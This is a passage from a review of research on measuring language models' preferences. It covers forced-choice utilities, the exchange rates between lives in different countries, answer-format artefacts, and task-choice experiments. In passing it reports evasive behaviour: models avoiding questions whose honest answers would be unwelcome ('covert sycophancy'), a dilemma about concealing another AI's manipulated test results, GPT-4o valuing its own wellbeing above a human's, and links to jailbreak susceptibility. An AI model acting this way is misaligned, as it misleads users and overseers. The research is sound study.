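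The personality types mostly describe style. The guide classes a short technical definition as "introverted" and a longer one with an analogy as "extraverted". It also classes a chronological list of Apollo 11 events as a sign of one type and a discussion of their meaning as a sign of another, but the prompt asks for a summary of "key events", which strongly favours the list. Sixteen of the 18 models were assigned one of two neighbouring types. They may well share a default persona, as Pei and colleagues suggest, but helpful answers to these prompts would produce the same result.

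### Picking the parts of a story

Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Landscape*, measure selection more directly, without a judge. They gave six models a list of 200 story constraints, covering events, characters, setting and style, and asked each to choose the 20 most useful for planning one piece of fiction. They repeated this 160 times per model under each of three instructions, shuffling the list every time to guard against position bias.

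The consistency of two runs is the number of constraints picked in both divided by the number picked in either. GPT-5 averaged 0.307 and Qwen-Max 0.082 over all pairs of runs under the basic instruction. This means two runs of GPT-5 share about nine of their 20 picks, and two runs of Qwen-Max share about three. Random picking would give two. In 160 runs GPT-5 never picked 77 of the 200 constraints, while Qwen-Max picked every one at least once.

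GPT-5 therefore has a fairly stable disposition in this task, while Qwen-Max has almost none. Jung and colleagues report how stable and how varied the picks are, and map them for comparison, but do not list each model's favourites. The map is useful because equally stable models can make different choices. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, were similarly consistent but favoured different regions of the map.

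Much of the selection also depends on the assigned role. When Jung and colleagues told GPT-5 to write as an optimist and then as a pessimist, its picks were about equally stable in both roles but fell in different parts of the map. The models also only planned a story, without having to write it, and they picked the 20 constraints they judged useful for the job. An editor might do the same for a novel she didn't want to read, so the picks may not show what a model likes.

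### Text with no topic

All of these studies give the model a task. Kwon and Zou (2026) tried to remove it in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* They had 16 open-weight models continue from 36 openings with no subject matter, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." They also left out the chat template, the markers that normally label the user's message and cue the assistant's reply.

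The 256,000 texts covered a wide range of subjects, but the model families differed in which they wrote about most often. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama's most frequent subject was literature, at 9.1%. DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6% of its texts, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models under study, assigned the subject labels, but the main findings held when Kwon and Zou tried other labellers.

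Kwon and Zou call these patterns topical preferences. They are certainly differences in content, and fairly stable ones, since the main results held across different random splits of the openings. But they disappear under a small change of context, when the chat template is restored. The models then often responded to the same openings as the default assistant persona with no task, asking for one with a short question such as what the user would like to think through.

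The topic shares reflect what a model's training has made likely when nothing else narrows down the next word. Kwon and Zou suspect, for instance, that Qwen's exam questions come from large amounts of exam material in its training data. The shares are not a guide to ability either. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its texts, yet its performance on legal tests is not necessarily worse than that of the other models. Repetition within a text is also weak evidence of a preference, because some texts got stuck in a loop, including one in which Llama repeated an invitation to follow a Facebook account.

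### Free essays and free time

Wang and colleagues prompted models as assistants and told them they could do as they liked. In the writing condition, 20 models each wrote 20 essays on any topic, in any format and style. Of the 400 essays, 336 were labelled "contemplative". The next most common labels were "whimsical" (19 essays) and "lyrical" (17). The most common topics were memory (38 essays) and attention (28).

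In the other condition, the models had a terminal and web access, and their activities differed much more. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw Mandelbrot sets (a fractal) or to program Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B often got confused by the tools and stopped early.

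The two results measure different things, so they don't establish that models write alike but prefer different things. "Contemplative" describes tone, which is part of style, while drawing a fractal is a choice. The closest thing to a choice in the essays is the topic, and agreement there was far weaker. The two most frequent topics together account for only 66 of the 400 essays. If the tool sessions had been labelled by mood, they might also have looked alike, with all of them labelled "curious".

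Llama 3.3 70B labelled the essays, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the tool sessions. Both were among the 20 models. Llama chose its tone labels without a fixed list, so it could have inflated the 84% by calling every quiet, abstract essay "contemplative". Human readers or a second model could check this on a sample of the essays. The tool sessions are less prone to this problem because the commands and web searches are recorded, and a program that draws a Mandelbrot set is easy to recognise.

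The conditions differ in their instructions as well as in their tools. For the tool sessions, Wang and colleagues told the models "You have some free time" and invited them to do whatever they'd like. The paper describes the essay condition in the same way, but the essay prompt in its appendix only offers complete freedom to write about anything, with no mention of free time.

Both instructions encourage particular kinds of output. "Free time" is an idea from human life, and many people online write about programming fractals in theirs. An invitation to write about anything resembles a creative writing exercise, where a reflective piece about memory would be a safe choice. A model could produce both results by continuing a familiar kind of scene. The comparison with Kwon and Zou also suggests that the instructions affect the output, since their models often asked for instructions when they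 had a chat template but no explicit permission to do as they pleased.

Separating the causes would require testing each of the two instructions with and without tools, and using the same set of labels across all four conditions. Replacing "free time" with a more neutral phrase, such as "no task is scheduled", would also help. If Claude Opus 4.6 still drew fractals and GPT 5.4 still read about astronomy, the case that these are preferences would be much stronger.

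Even without that experiment, the tool sessions are harder to explain away than the essays. Every model received the same cue, so the cue alone cannot explain why they responded differently. Lack of skill may explain the weakest models' short sessions, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, since both can draw a fractal or find the news. They seem to have different dispositions when offered free time and a terminal, but with 20 sessions per model and one wording, it is too early to say how far those dispositions extend.

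## Hypothetical choices and the artefacts they pick up

Asking a model to choose between two described options takes far fewer resources than giving it tools and free time. It also works for outcomes no experimenter could bring about, such as a fall in global poverty. But the answer is usually a single letter, and the model never has to act on it, so anything that affects which letter it writes can look like a preference.

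### Ranking 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, including "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's." They gave a model two of these as options A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. They tested 23 models this way, showing each pair in both orders and usually running each prompt ten times at temperature 1.

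Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked about a random selection, fitted utilities to the answers, and then added pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had seldom appeared in earlier questions. Pairs with similar utilities are the most informative, because the model's choice is easy to predict when the utilities are far apart.

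To fit the utilities they used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the outcome with the higher draw wins the comparison. This gives

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

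The Bradley–Terry model gives each option one number, while this model gives it two. The mean measures how high the option ranks, and the variance measures how erratic the choices about it are. Suppose the mean of X is 1 higher than the mean of Y. If both variances are 0.5, X wins 84% of the time. If the variance of Y is 3.5 instead, X wins only 69% of the time. The variance is useful when a vague description draws inconsistent answers. Converting the gap between two means to Elo points also requires the variances.

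Mazeika and colleagues found that choices were more coherent in more capable models, using scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, to measure capability. Stronger models picked the same outcome more consistently when the prompt varied. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled three-outcome sets formed a cycle. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fit better in stronger models. Gambles followed the same pattern. In stronger models, for example, the utility of a 50% chance of $100 was closer to the average of the utilities of winning and of getting nothing. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense". They also trained probes to read the utilities from the models' internal activations.

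One ranking also fits the choices of newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven of them, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst case. These results don't show whether such utilities motivate a model to work.

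The ranking may not deserve to be called a value system. Any model that understands the options would show much of the same coherence. For example, a weak model that sometimes fails to recognise that $500,000 is better than $10 will produce more preference cycles than a strong one. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of capable models resemble one another, which they suspect is due to overlapping training data. Models that had learned how people generally rank kayaks, jobs and disasters would show both the coherence and the resemblance.

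The ranking may also reflect a role the model is playing. When the prompt began "You are Joe Biden" or named another politician, the same procedure produced a set of utilities for each politician. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) If a one-line instruction can give a model the utilities of a simulated politician, the utilities measured without that instruction may be those of the default assistant, or of an imagined person who could use a kayak.

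### Ten lives for one

The most widely discussed result concerns human lives. Mazeika and colleagues wrote outcomes that varied both the country and the number of people, and fitted a curve for each country:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here $N$ is the number of lives, $b_X$ is the utility of one life, and $a_X$ determines how fast utility rises with the number. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. The exchange rate between two countries comes from the numbers of lives at which their utilities are equal. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

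**A worked example.** Take invented values that give the same rate: $a = 0.5$ for both countries, $b = 0.65$ for Japan and $b = -0.50$ for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 0.65, and the matching number of American lives solves

$$0.5 \ln N - 0.50 = 0.65, \qquad \ln N = \frac{1.15}{0.5} = 2.3, \qquad N \approx 10$$

If every outcome has a variance of 0.5, a model with these utilities picks one Japanese life over one American life 87% of the time.

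If the slope for both countries is halved to 0.25, the model still picks the Japanese life 87% of the time when the numbers are equal, but the exchange rate rises to about 100, because the same gap of 1.15 is divided by a smaller slope. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a strong response to the country or from a weak response to the number of lives. Both are bad in a model that might allocate aid, but a weak response to numbers doesn't necessarily mean that the model values one person as much as a hundred others.

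The exchange rate can also vary with the number of lives. If the American slope falls to 0.4 and the Japanese slope stays the same, one Japanese life is worth 18 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives are worth about 5,600 American lives, or 56 each. "Ten to one" is a summary of two fitted curves, and the individual choices used to fit them are easier to interpret.

### General principles and concrete scenarios

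A model might rank abstract options in one way and choose differently once a situation has details. Gu and colleagues tested this with 23 general questions, such as the one about sacrificing one life to save five. They asked each question in ten paraphrases to estimate how often the model endorsed the principle. They then gave it concrete versions that varied one factor at a time, and measured

$$D = |P(\text{principle} \mid \text{context}) - P(\text{principle})|$$

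which is 0 if the model follows the principle as often in the concrete versions as it endorses it in general. The average was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 scored 1.000, a complete reversal.

A model can get a high score even if its choices consistently follow a single sensible rule. Suppose a model always agrees that one life may be sacrificed to save five. It then faces five versions of the self-driving car problem, in which swerving saves five pedestrians but kills one, two, three, four or five other people. If it swerves only when this saves at least two more lives than it takes, it swerves in three of the five versions. Its deviation is 0.4, slightly above the averages that Gu and colleagues report.

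Other questions don't match their scenarios very well. One is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes, but in its scenario a nurse walks into a room and the model must choose "she" or "he". Neither option lets the model avoid assuming the nurse's gender. The answers would be more informative if "they" were an option, or if the analysis compared the model's pronoun choices for the nurse and for the engineer in the companion prompt.

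In a larger study, *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn 1,040 yes-or-no questions about AI risk into detailed dilemmas, of which they kept 3,000. In one, the model is told that another AI has manipulated its test results, but that exposing this would halt promising trials for terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also labelled each action with the values that support it, from a list of 16 that includes truthfulness, privacy and care. If the model chooses to report the manipulation, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection, and each value's wins and losses determine its Elo score.

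Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values was more important, using five wordings. The correlation between the ranking from these answers and the ranking from the dilemmas was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models put privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas. With only 16 values, a rank correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the rankings look unrelated rather than reversed.

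The dilemma ranking may partly reflect the design of the dilemmas. Chiu and colleagues built them around risky behaviour, and some values tend to appear on the risky side. Actions labelled with creativity, for example, were 2.89 times as likely to involve power-seeking as actions without that label. A model that avoided the risky option would therefore push creativity down the ranking even if it had no preference about creativity.

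The dilemma choices that Chiu and colleagues call revealed preferences are as hypothetical as the ones about the self-driving car. A model that chooses to expose the manipulated trial doesn't actually file a report or stop a trial. Still, the mismatch between the two rankings means that researchers shouldn't use the values a model claims to hold to predict its answers to dilemmas.

Some evidence links the rankings to behaviour outside the dilemmas. Chiu and colleagues compared the Elo scores of 28 models with their results on HarmBench, which tests whether models can be made to produce harmful material. Models that ranked privacy higher tended to be safer (a correlation of 0.51), and those that ranked care higher tended to be less safe (−0.48). Six of the 16 values correlated significantly with safety, when chance alone would produce about one. But many of the 28 models are different sizes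 of the same product, so training by the same developer could explain both the rankings and the safety scores.

### Allowing the model not to choose

All these studies force a choice, so a weak tendency looks the same as a firm priority. To find out how much this matters, *Mind the Gap* tested 24 models on the same 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas, with and without two neutral answers as options. It left neutral answers out of the rankings.

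| Direct questions about values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Neutral answers plausibly explain the middle result. Every model gave one at least 48.2% of the time when asked to compare two values in the abstract. On this explanation, forced choice would have turned those comparisons into arbitrary picks, and removing them leaves the ones on which the model has a more definite preference. A researcher could test this by discarding the same number of forced answers at random. If the correlation rose just as much, the explanation would be wrong.

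The drop in the last row comes mostly from a shortage of data. Suppose a model answers "depends" to 95% of the dilemmas. That leaves only 150 for ranking 16 values, which can form 120 pairs. Those 150 are also unrepresentative, because they are probably the dilemmas in which one action is plainly better, so the model's choices are better evidence of which dilemmas are one-sided than of which values it puts first.

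The answer format also affects whether more capable models look more consistent. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, agreement between the two rankings was unrelated to capability when models had to choose an option every time. When models could give neutral answers, but only to the direct questions, agreement rose with capability (correlation 0.58).

*Mind the Gap* also put each model's own stated ranking of values in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) before giving it the dilemmas. This rarely brought a model's choices closer to its ranking, and it consistently moved the Claude models' choices further from theirs. The result suggests that the lists are a poor summary of how the models choose. It doesn't prove that the models disregard their stated values, because a ranked list of 16 values gives little guidance when each action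 serves several of them.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) applied a similar test to the value of lives in different countries. GPT-4o compared the same 11 countries that Mazeika and colleagues used, in pairs and in both directions. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

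Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that the original hierarchy was largely a product of forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny favouring any country when asked directly and still show a bias across many choices. On that view, "No preference" is an answer the model has been trained to give, and forced choice reveals the bias behind it. Position bias doesn't decide between these two readings, because both studies presented the countries in both orders, so a habit of picking A would have cancelled out.

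Both interpretations fit the data. GPT-4o could value the lives equally and break ties using some faint association, or it could value them unequally and avoid revealing it. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings rather than fitting exchange rates, so their experiment doesn't show whether the ten-to-one figure would hold if a neutral option were offered. The finding does rule out treating the forced-choice hierarchy as the model's considered view of whose life matters more.

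### Order, wording and answering habits

Changing a question's format without changing its meaning can also change the answer. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, reversed the order of the answer options, and switched between asking for an option's number and asking for its full text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between people in different countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

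They then had the models judge 600 pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions. Telling the model it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also changed them significantly on three. The role's effect is less surprising than Khan and colleagues suggest, since a manager and a career coach could reasonably look for different things in a letter.

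Wording can also create a difference between models. In 2025, Pfeffer and colleagues reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, was more utilitarian in moral dilemmas than GPT-4o. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated the test with four OpenAI models and four versions of each prompt. When the trolley problem was reworded to remove a misleading frame and make it harder to recognise, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99–100% of the time, as the reasoning models did, so the earlier difference had depended on one prompt.

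Many questionnaires contain items that point in opposite directions, so researchers can measure how much of a result is habit. An anxious respondent should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", while one who agrees out of habit will agree with both.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this to separate the two. Let $F$ be a respondent's average answer to items that point towards the trait, $R$ the average for items that point away from it, and $m$ the midpoint of the scale. Then

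$$\text{trait} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(F - R), \qquad \text{habit} = \tfrac{1}{2}(F + R) - m$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that averages 4 on the worry items and 2 on the calm items has a trait score of 4 and no habit of agreeing. A model that averages 4 on both has a neutral trait score of 3 and an agreeing habit of +1. A questionnaire with only worry items would give both models the same anxiety score.

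Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models and compared the results with answers from 20,993 people. For anxiety, agreement with the worry items and agreement with the calm items had a correlation of −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so models that agreed more with one set also tended to agree more with the other. A correlation of $\rho$ implies that a habit of agreeing regardless of content accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the systematic differences between respondents, or 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits in the inventory, the shares were 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

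These shares describe differences between models, not the makeup of any one model's answers. If developers had trained every model to be equally calm and agreeable, the models' traits would vary little, and habit would account for most of the remaining variation. The data don't fit that explanation very well, because the models clustered near the middle of each trait scale, where uniformly calm and agreeable assistants would not be.

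The problem extends to tasks that look more like choices. Meyer and colleagues also used 24 measures of risk-taking, including choices between lotteries. If the risky lottery is always option B, a habit of picking B looks like a preference for risk. Across all 29 measures, the models' answers seemed consistent when the items pointed the same way, but this consistency disappeared as the share of reversed items approached half. The correlation between that share and consistency was −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people. The habits were weaker in proprietary models than in open-weight ones but still stronger than in the average person. They went in both directions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain them.

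### When self-reports predict behaviour

Personality inventories are also very general, and even in people, broad traits predict particular actions poorly. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about the specific task they were about to do, for example whether they intended to flip cards carefully in a card game, and then had them do it. They ran each model about 54 times per task, varying the temperature, the random seed, the system prompt and the policy that the questions described. A positive correlation means that runs of the same model with a stronger stated intention also showed more of the matching behaviour.

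The results depended heavily on whether the questions and the task were in the same conversation.

| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to others' opinions | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Excluding the stereotype task, the average correlation in a shared conversation was 0.40, about what psychologists find between people's intentions and their actions. The broad personality traits predicted almost nothing on the same tasks.

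In a shared conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues, which makes its behaviour easier to predict for reasons that have little to do with preference. Models also tended to adopt whatever policy the questions had asked them to rate, which explains why the correlation for giving in to others disappeared in separate conversations. Stated intentions were fairly similar in both settings, but behaviour differed. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall.

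Stereotypes are the odd case, since models produced more of them in runs where they stated a stronger intention to avoid them. That relationship was stable across conversations, so the self-reports did predict behaviour, but in the wrong direction. Assigning detailed personas made the self-reports more consistent but did not restore their link to behaviour. For anyone who wants to question a model instead of watching it work, the safest conclusion is that a self-report is useful when someone has checked it against the same behaviour in a separate conversation.

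### How well the usual remedies work

Mazeika and colleagues defend their method with checks on order, repetition, wording and prediction. Each deals with a different weakness.

Counterbalancing, or showing every pair in both orders, controls for position bias in forced choices, much as reversed items control for agreement bias in questionnaires. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always answering "A" indicates indifference. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently chose the money when the amount was raised to $10,000 and the car when it was lowered to $1,000. Averaging over the two orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

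A constant position bias would produce the same pattern even if the model weren't signalling indifference. If first place always adds 3 to the log-odds of an option being chosen, a model that is indifferent between two options picks the first one 95% of the time in either order. If it prefers one by 6, that option wins at least 95% of the time even from second place, so the bias is only visible when the options are close. The car example therefore isn't evidence that the model is signalling indifference, though counterbalancing is the right remedy under either explanation.

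**Repeated sampling.** Sampling ten answers in each of the two orders gives 20 per pair. If the true rate is 50%, the observed rate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, which is acceptable because the fit combines many pairs. Repetition reduces the error from random draws, but it doesn't remove the bias from a misleading prompt.

**Rewording.** Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, changed the labels and inserted them in long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. This result is compatible with Khan and colleagues' apparently contrary finding, because a high correlation over hundreds of varied outcomes depends mostly on large gaps in utility between them.

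Suppose true utilities have a standard deviation of 1.5, and each rewording shifts every outcome's utility by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. The utilities from two wordings will then have a correlation of 0.96, yet two outcomes that are truly 0.2 apart will come out in the wrong order about 32% of the time. A study that makes claims about countries should therefore report how stable the comparisons between them are, since the order of two countries can be unreliable even when the ranking as a whole is dependable.

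**Held-out prediction.** Testing a ranking on choices left out of the fit guards against overfitting, but not against an artefact that affects all the choices. If a model always picked the option with the longer description, its choices would be perfectly transitive and unaffected by order, and a fitted ranking could predict held-out pairs almost perfectly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports 94.4% accuracy, which shows that one ranking fits the choices but not what the ranking measures. A harder test would be to predict choices under wordings and answer formats that were left out of the fit entirely.

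### Settling a disputed ranking

The dispute over the value of lives shows what a well-run hypothetical study can establish. Such a study would present the options in both orders and with several sets of labels, and keep some wordings out of the fit. It would also offer a neutral option when the numbers of lives are unequal, a combination that neither Mazeika nor Khan and colleagues reported. Suppose a model favours Japanese lives over American ones under forced choice. The study would add the neutral option and have the model compare one Japanese life with one American life, and then one Japanese life with three American lives.

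| One against one | One Japanese against three American | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | Three American | It counts lives, and the forced-choice ranking came from breaking ties |
| No preference | One Japanese | It has an unequal valuation that it doesn't state when the numbers are equal |
| No preference | No preference | It avoids comparing lives, and another kind of test is needed |
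| One Japanese | One Japanese | It has an unequal valuation and states it openly |

If the second or fourth pattern held up in new wordings, and in conversations that assigned no role, the researchers could fairly say that the default assistant has a stable disposition to choose fewer Japanese lives over more American ones when asked. This preference in hypothetical choices would be a good reason to check how the model handles a real decision about aid or medical care, since the researchers could not infer that from the hypothetical choices alone.

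Researchers can't follow up on many of the 500 outcomes this way, because nobody can give a language model a kayak or a job at McDonald's. Choices between tasks are easier to test, because researchers can have the model do the task it picks.

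## Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues gave pairs of tasks to 20 models from ten developers and told each model to pick one task and do it. Some pairs were a shorter and a longer version of the same chore, others were two Quora-style questions, and others were two professional assignments. Each time, the model had to write A or B on the first line and then start the task immediately.

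### The analogy with paid experiments

Economists distrust answers that have no consequences. A woman who is asked whether she would take a safe $20 or an even chance of $50 can make herself sound bolder than she is. Experimenters often address this by collecting many such choices, drawing one at random and paying it out. Any choice might be the one that counts, so she does best by picking what she wants every time. Economists call such a design incentive-compatible. Wang and colleagues claim that their experiments work the same way, because a model that picks the task it likes less then has to do it.

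### Tedious and creative chores

Three kinds of task were tedious: converting Fahrenheit temperatures to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. Three were creative: writing crossword clues, one-sentence metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. Each choice was between $n$ and $2n$ items of the same kind, from 5 against 10 up to 80 against 160. Metaphors take more words each, so those choices ranged from 1 against 2 to 16 against 32. Each model made 900 choices, with 30 trials at each of five sizes for all six kinds of task.

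A model that picks the shorter list may simply avoid long answers, whatever they contain. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative chores at the same output length. For each model and kind of chore they fitted

$$P(\text{shorter}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b \log_2 T)}}$$

where $T$ is the average number of tokens the shorter version takes, including any reasoning. They averaged this curve over most of the model's range of lengths and subtracted the creative average from the tedious one. A model that picks the shorter version 80% of the time for tedious chores and 55% for creative ones has a gap of 0.25. If it picks the shorter version 80% of the time for both, the gap is zero, however much it avoids long answers.

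Models generally had a positive gap, which Wang and colleagues call tedium aversion. The gap grew with capability, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though with so few models the second result could be chance (p = 0.10). More capable reasoning models tended to choose both shorter tedious lists and longer creative ones.

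Saving effort doesn't explain this pattern, because a model that was minimizing tokens would choose the short creative version too. The risk of visible mistakes might explain it. A temperature conversion can be marked wrong and a metaphor can't, so a longer list adds chances for error only in the tedious task. More capable models probably make fewer such mistakes, yet their aversion was stronger, which counts against this explanation unless they are also better at predicting errors. It is harder to rule out that the models chose the output that seemed more useful. Thirty-two metaphors give a reader more to choose from than 16, but 160 temperatures converted by hand may well be useful to nobody.

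Position bias may also account for part of the trend with capability. The order of the options was random, but the tedium analysis had no term for position, so a strong bias pulls the rate at which a model chooses the shorter list towards 50%. With a bias of 400 Elo points, a model that would otherwise choose the shorter list 73% of the time chooses it only 59% of the time. If less capable models have a stronger bias in this task, their gaps will look smaller even when their aversion is just as strong.

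### Which questions models choose to answer

For the second experiment, a language model labelled 40,000 questions that people had posted on Quora, and a person then selected 180 of them, 20 in each of nine categories. For a tenth category, "leisure", Wang and colleagues took texts that the models themselves had written with complete freedom and had Llama 3.3 70B invent a casual question that each text might answer. For example, an essay about fungi became a question about what makes fungi so special. Wang and colleagues paired each of the 20 questions in a category with one question from every other category, which made 900 pairs per model.

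Leisure ranked first for nearly every model, often by hundreds of Elo points. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting followed. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgements scored strongly negative for all 20 models. The gap between the top and bottom categories was typically over 600 points. The models' category scores largely agreed, with a median pairwise rank correlation of 0.79.

The leisure result shows some consistency between two quite different tests, since models favoured questions about the kind of thing they had written when free to choose. But "leisure" may not be the right name for what they favoured. The fungi question could also belong with the concept explanations, which were already popular. The leisure questions were also the only ones written by a language model, so the models may have been responding to some feature of its wording. A simple control would be to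 have Llama invent questions from ordinary troubleshooting answers and test whether models also prefer those to the human originals.

Another analysis covered 514 questions and 15 features, such as grammar, tone and how useful an answer could be. It estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant.

| Feature of the question | Effect (Elo points) | Chance of being picked over a question without it |
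|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that an answer causes harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |

Models also preferred well-written questions and questions from people who sounded distressed. The obscenity figure is large but is based on few examples, because 94% of the labels for that feature were "none".

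Wang and colleagues call the aversion to uncomfortable truths covert sycophancy. Earlier models flattered their users, and in their view newer ones avoid questions whose honest answers would displease. The avoidance appears in all 20 models, but "sycophancy" implies a motive that the experiment doesn't isolate. The experimenter offers the model two questions written by someone else, so skipping one doesn't flatter anyone. In ordinary use the model has no second question to choose, so if it wanted to avoid displeasing the user, it would have to answer evasively. A useful check would be to test whether models answer these questions less honestly when they have no alternative.

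Another problem is that each model labelled the questions itself in the main analysis, and whatever makes a model avoid a question may also make it label an honest answer as unwelcome. Using the labels that most models agreed on gave the same overall pattern, but the estimates from the two sets of labels had a correlation of only 0.64 and differed most on obscenity and uncomfortable truths. The effect was stronger under a model's own labels, which Wang and colleagues take as support for their claim, but this circularity would also produce a stronger effect.

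### Real estate comes last

The third experiment used GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic assignments from 44 occupations. Wang and colleagues took 20 tasks from each of nine sectors and paired them across sectors, which gave 720 pairs per model. Professional, scientific and technical services ranked highest. Real estate, retail, and finance and insurance had negative scores, while manufacturing and health care scored close to zero.

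Models agreed with each other less on tasks than on the questions. The median rank correlation between two models' sector scores was 0.53, and some pairs had correlations near zero or slightly negative. Some of this disagreement may be noise from position bias, which was often larger with tasks. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever task came first by 964 points, so its scores depend on the rare cases where it picked the second.

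The model also had less at stake in its choice in this experiment. The software stopped each answer after 300 tokens to save money. Wang and colleagues fairly reply that the model couldn't know this when it chose. But according to the prompt, the model would be assigned one of the two tasks, and any reference files would arrive "at the time of completion". A model could reasonably infer that the real work would come later, even though the prompt also included an instruction to begin.

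Missing files might also affect the ranking. If real estate assignments depend more often on a spreadsheet or lease that the model hasn't been given, the sector's low score may reflect the missing document. Wang and colleagues acknowledge more generally that any feature that correlates with a label could be responsible for the preference.

### Are more capable models more consistent?

Wang and colleagues found fewer preference cycles in more capable models, as Mazeika and colleagues did for hypothetical outcomes. On the Quora-style questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67. Without the six models whose position bias was at least 200 points, it was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On the occupational tasks, dropping seven such models left a correlation of −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models.

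Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models, because a model whose choices form cycles is incoherent whatever causes the cycles. This is a good argument if the concern is that someone could exploit the model, but it is weaker if the aim is to learn how firmly the model prefers some tasks to others, because a habit of picking the first option has nothing to do with the tasks.

They also found that more capable models had stronger preferences, meaning that the fitted probabilities were further from 50%. Stronger preferences can themselves reduce cycles, so a fall in cycles doesn't necessarily mean that a model's preferences are better ordered. If three tasks have scores 200 points apart, their underlying order is perfectly transitive, but a model that answers once per pair will still produce a cycle about 10.5% of the time through random variation. With gaps of 400 points, the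 figure is 1.6%. The strength measure has the advantage of removing the estimated position bias, and it rose with capability on both the questions and the occupational tasks (correlations of 0.51 and 0.55).

### Anthropic's tests of its own models

Anthropic has published task-preference tests in its Claude system cards, which are long reports on a model's abilities and safety. The 2025 card for Claude 4 reported that Claude Opus 4 had a strong aversion to harmful tasks and weaker preferences for easier tasks and for tasks that left it a free choice.

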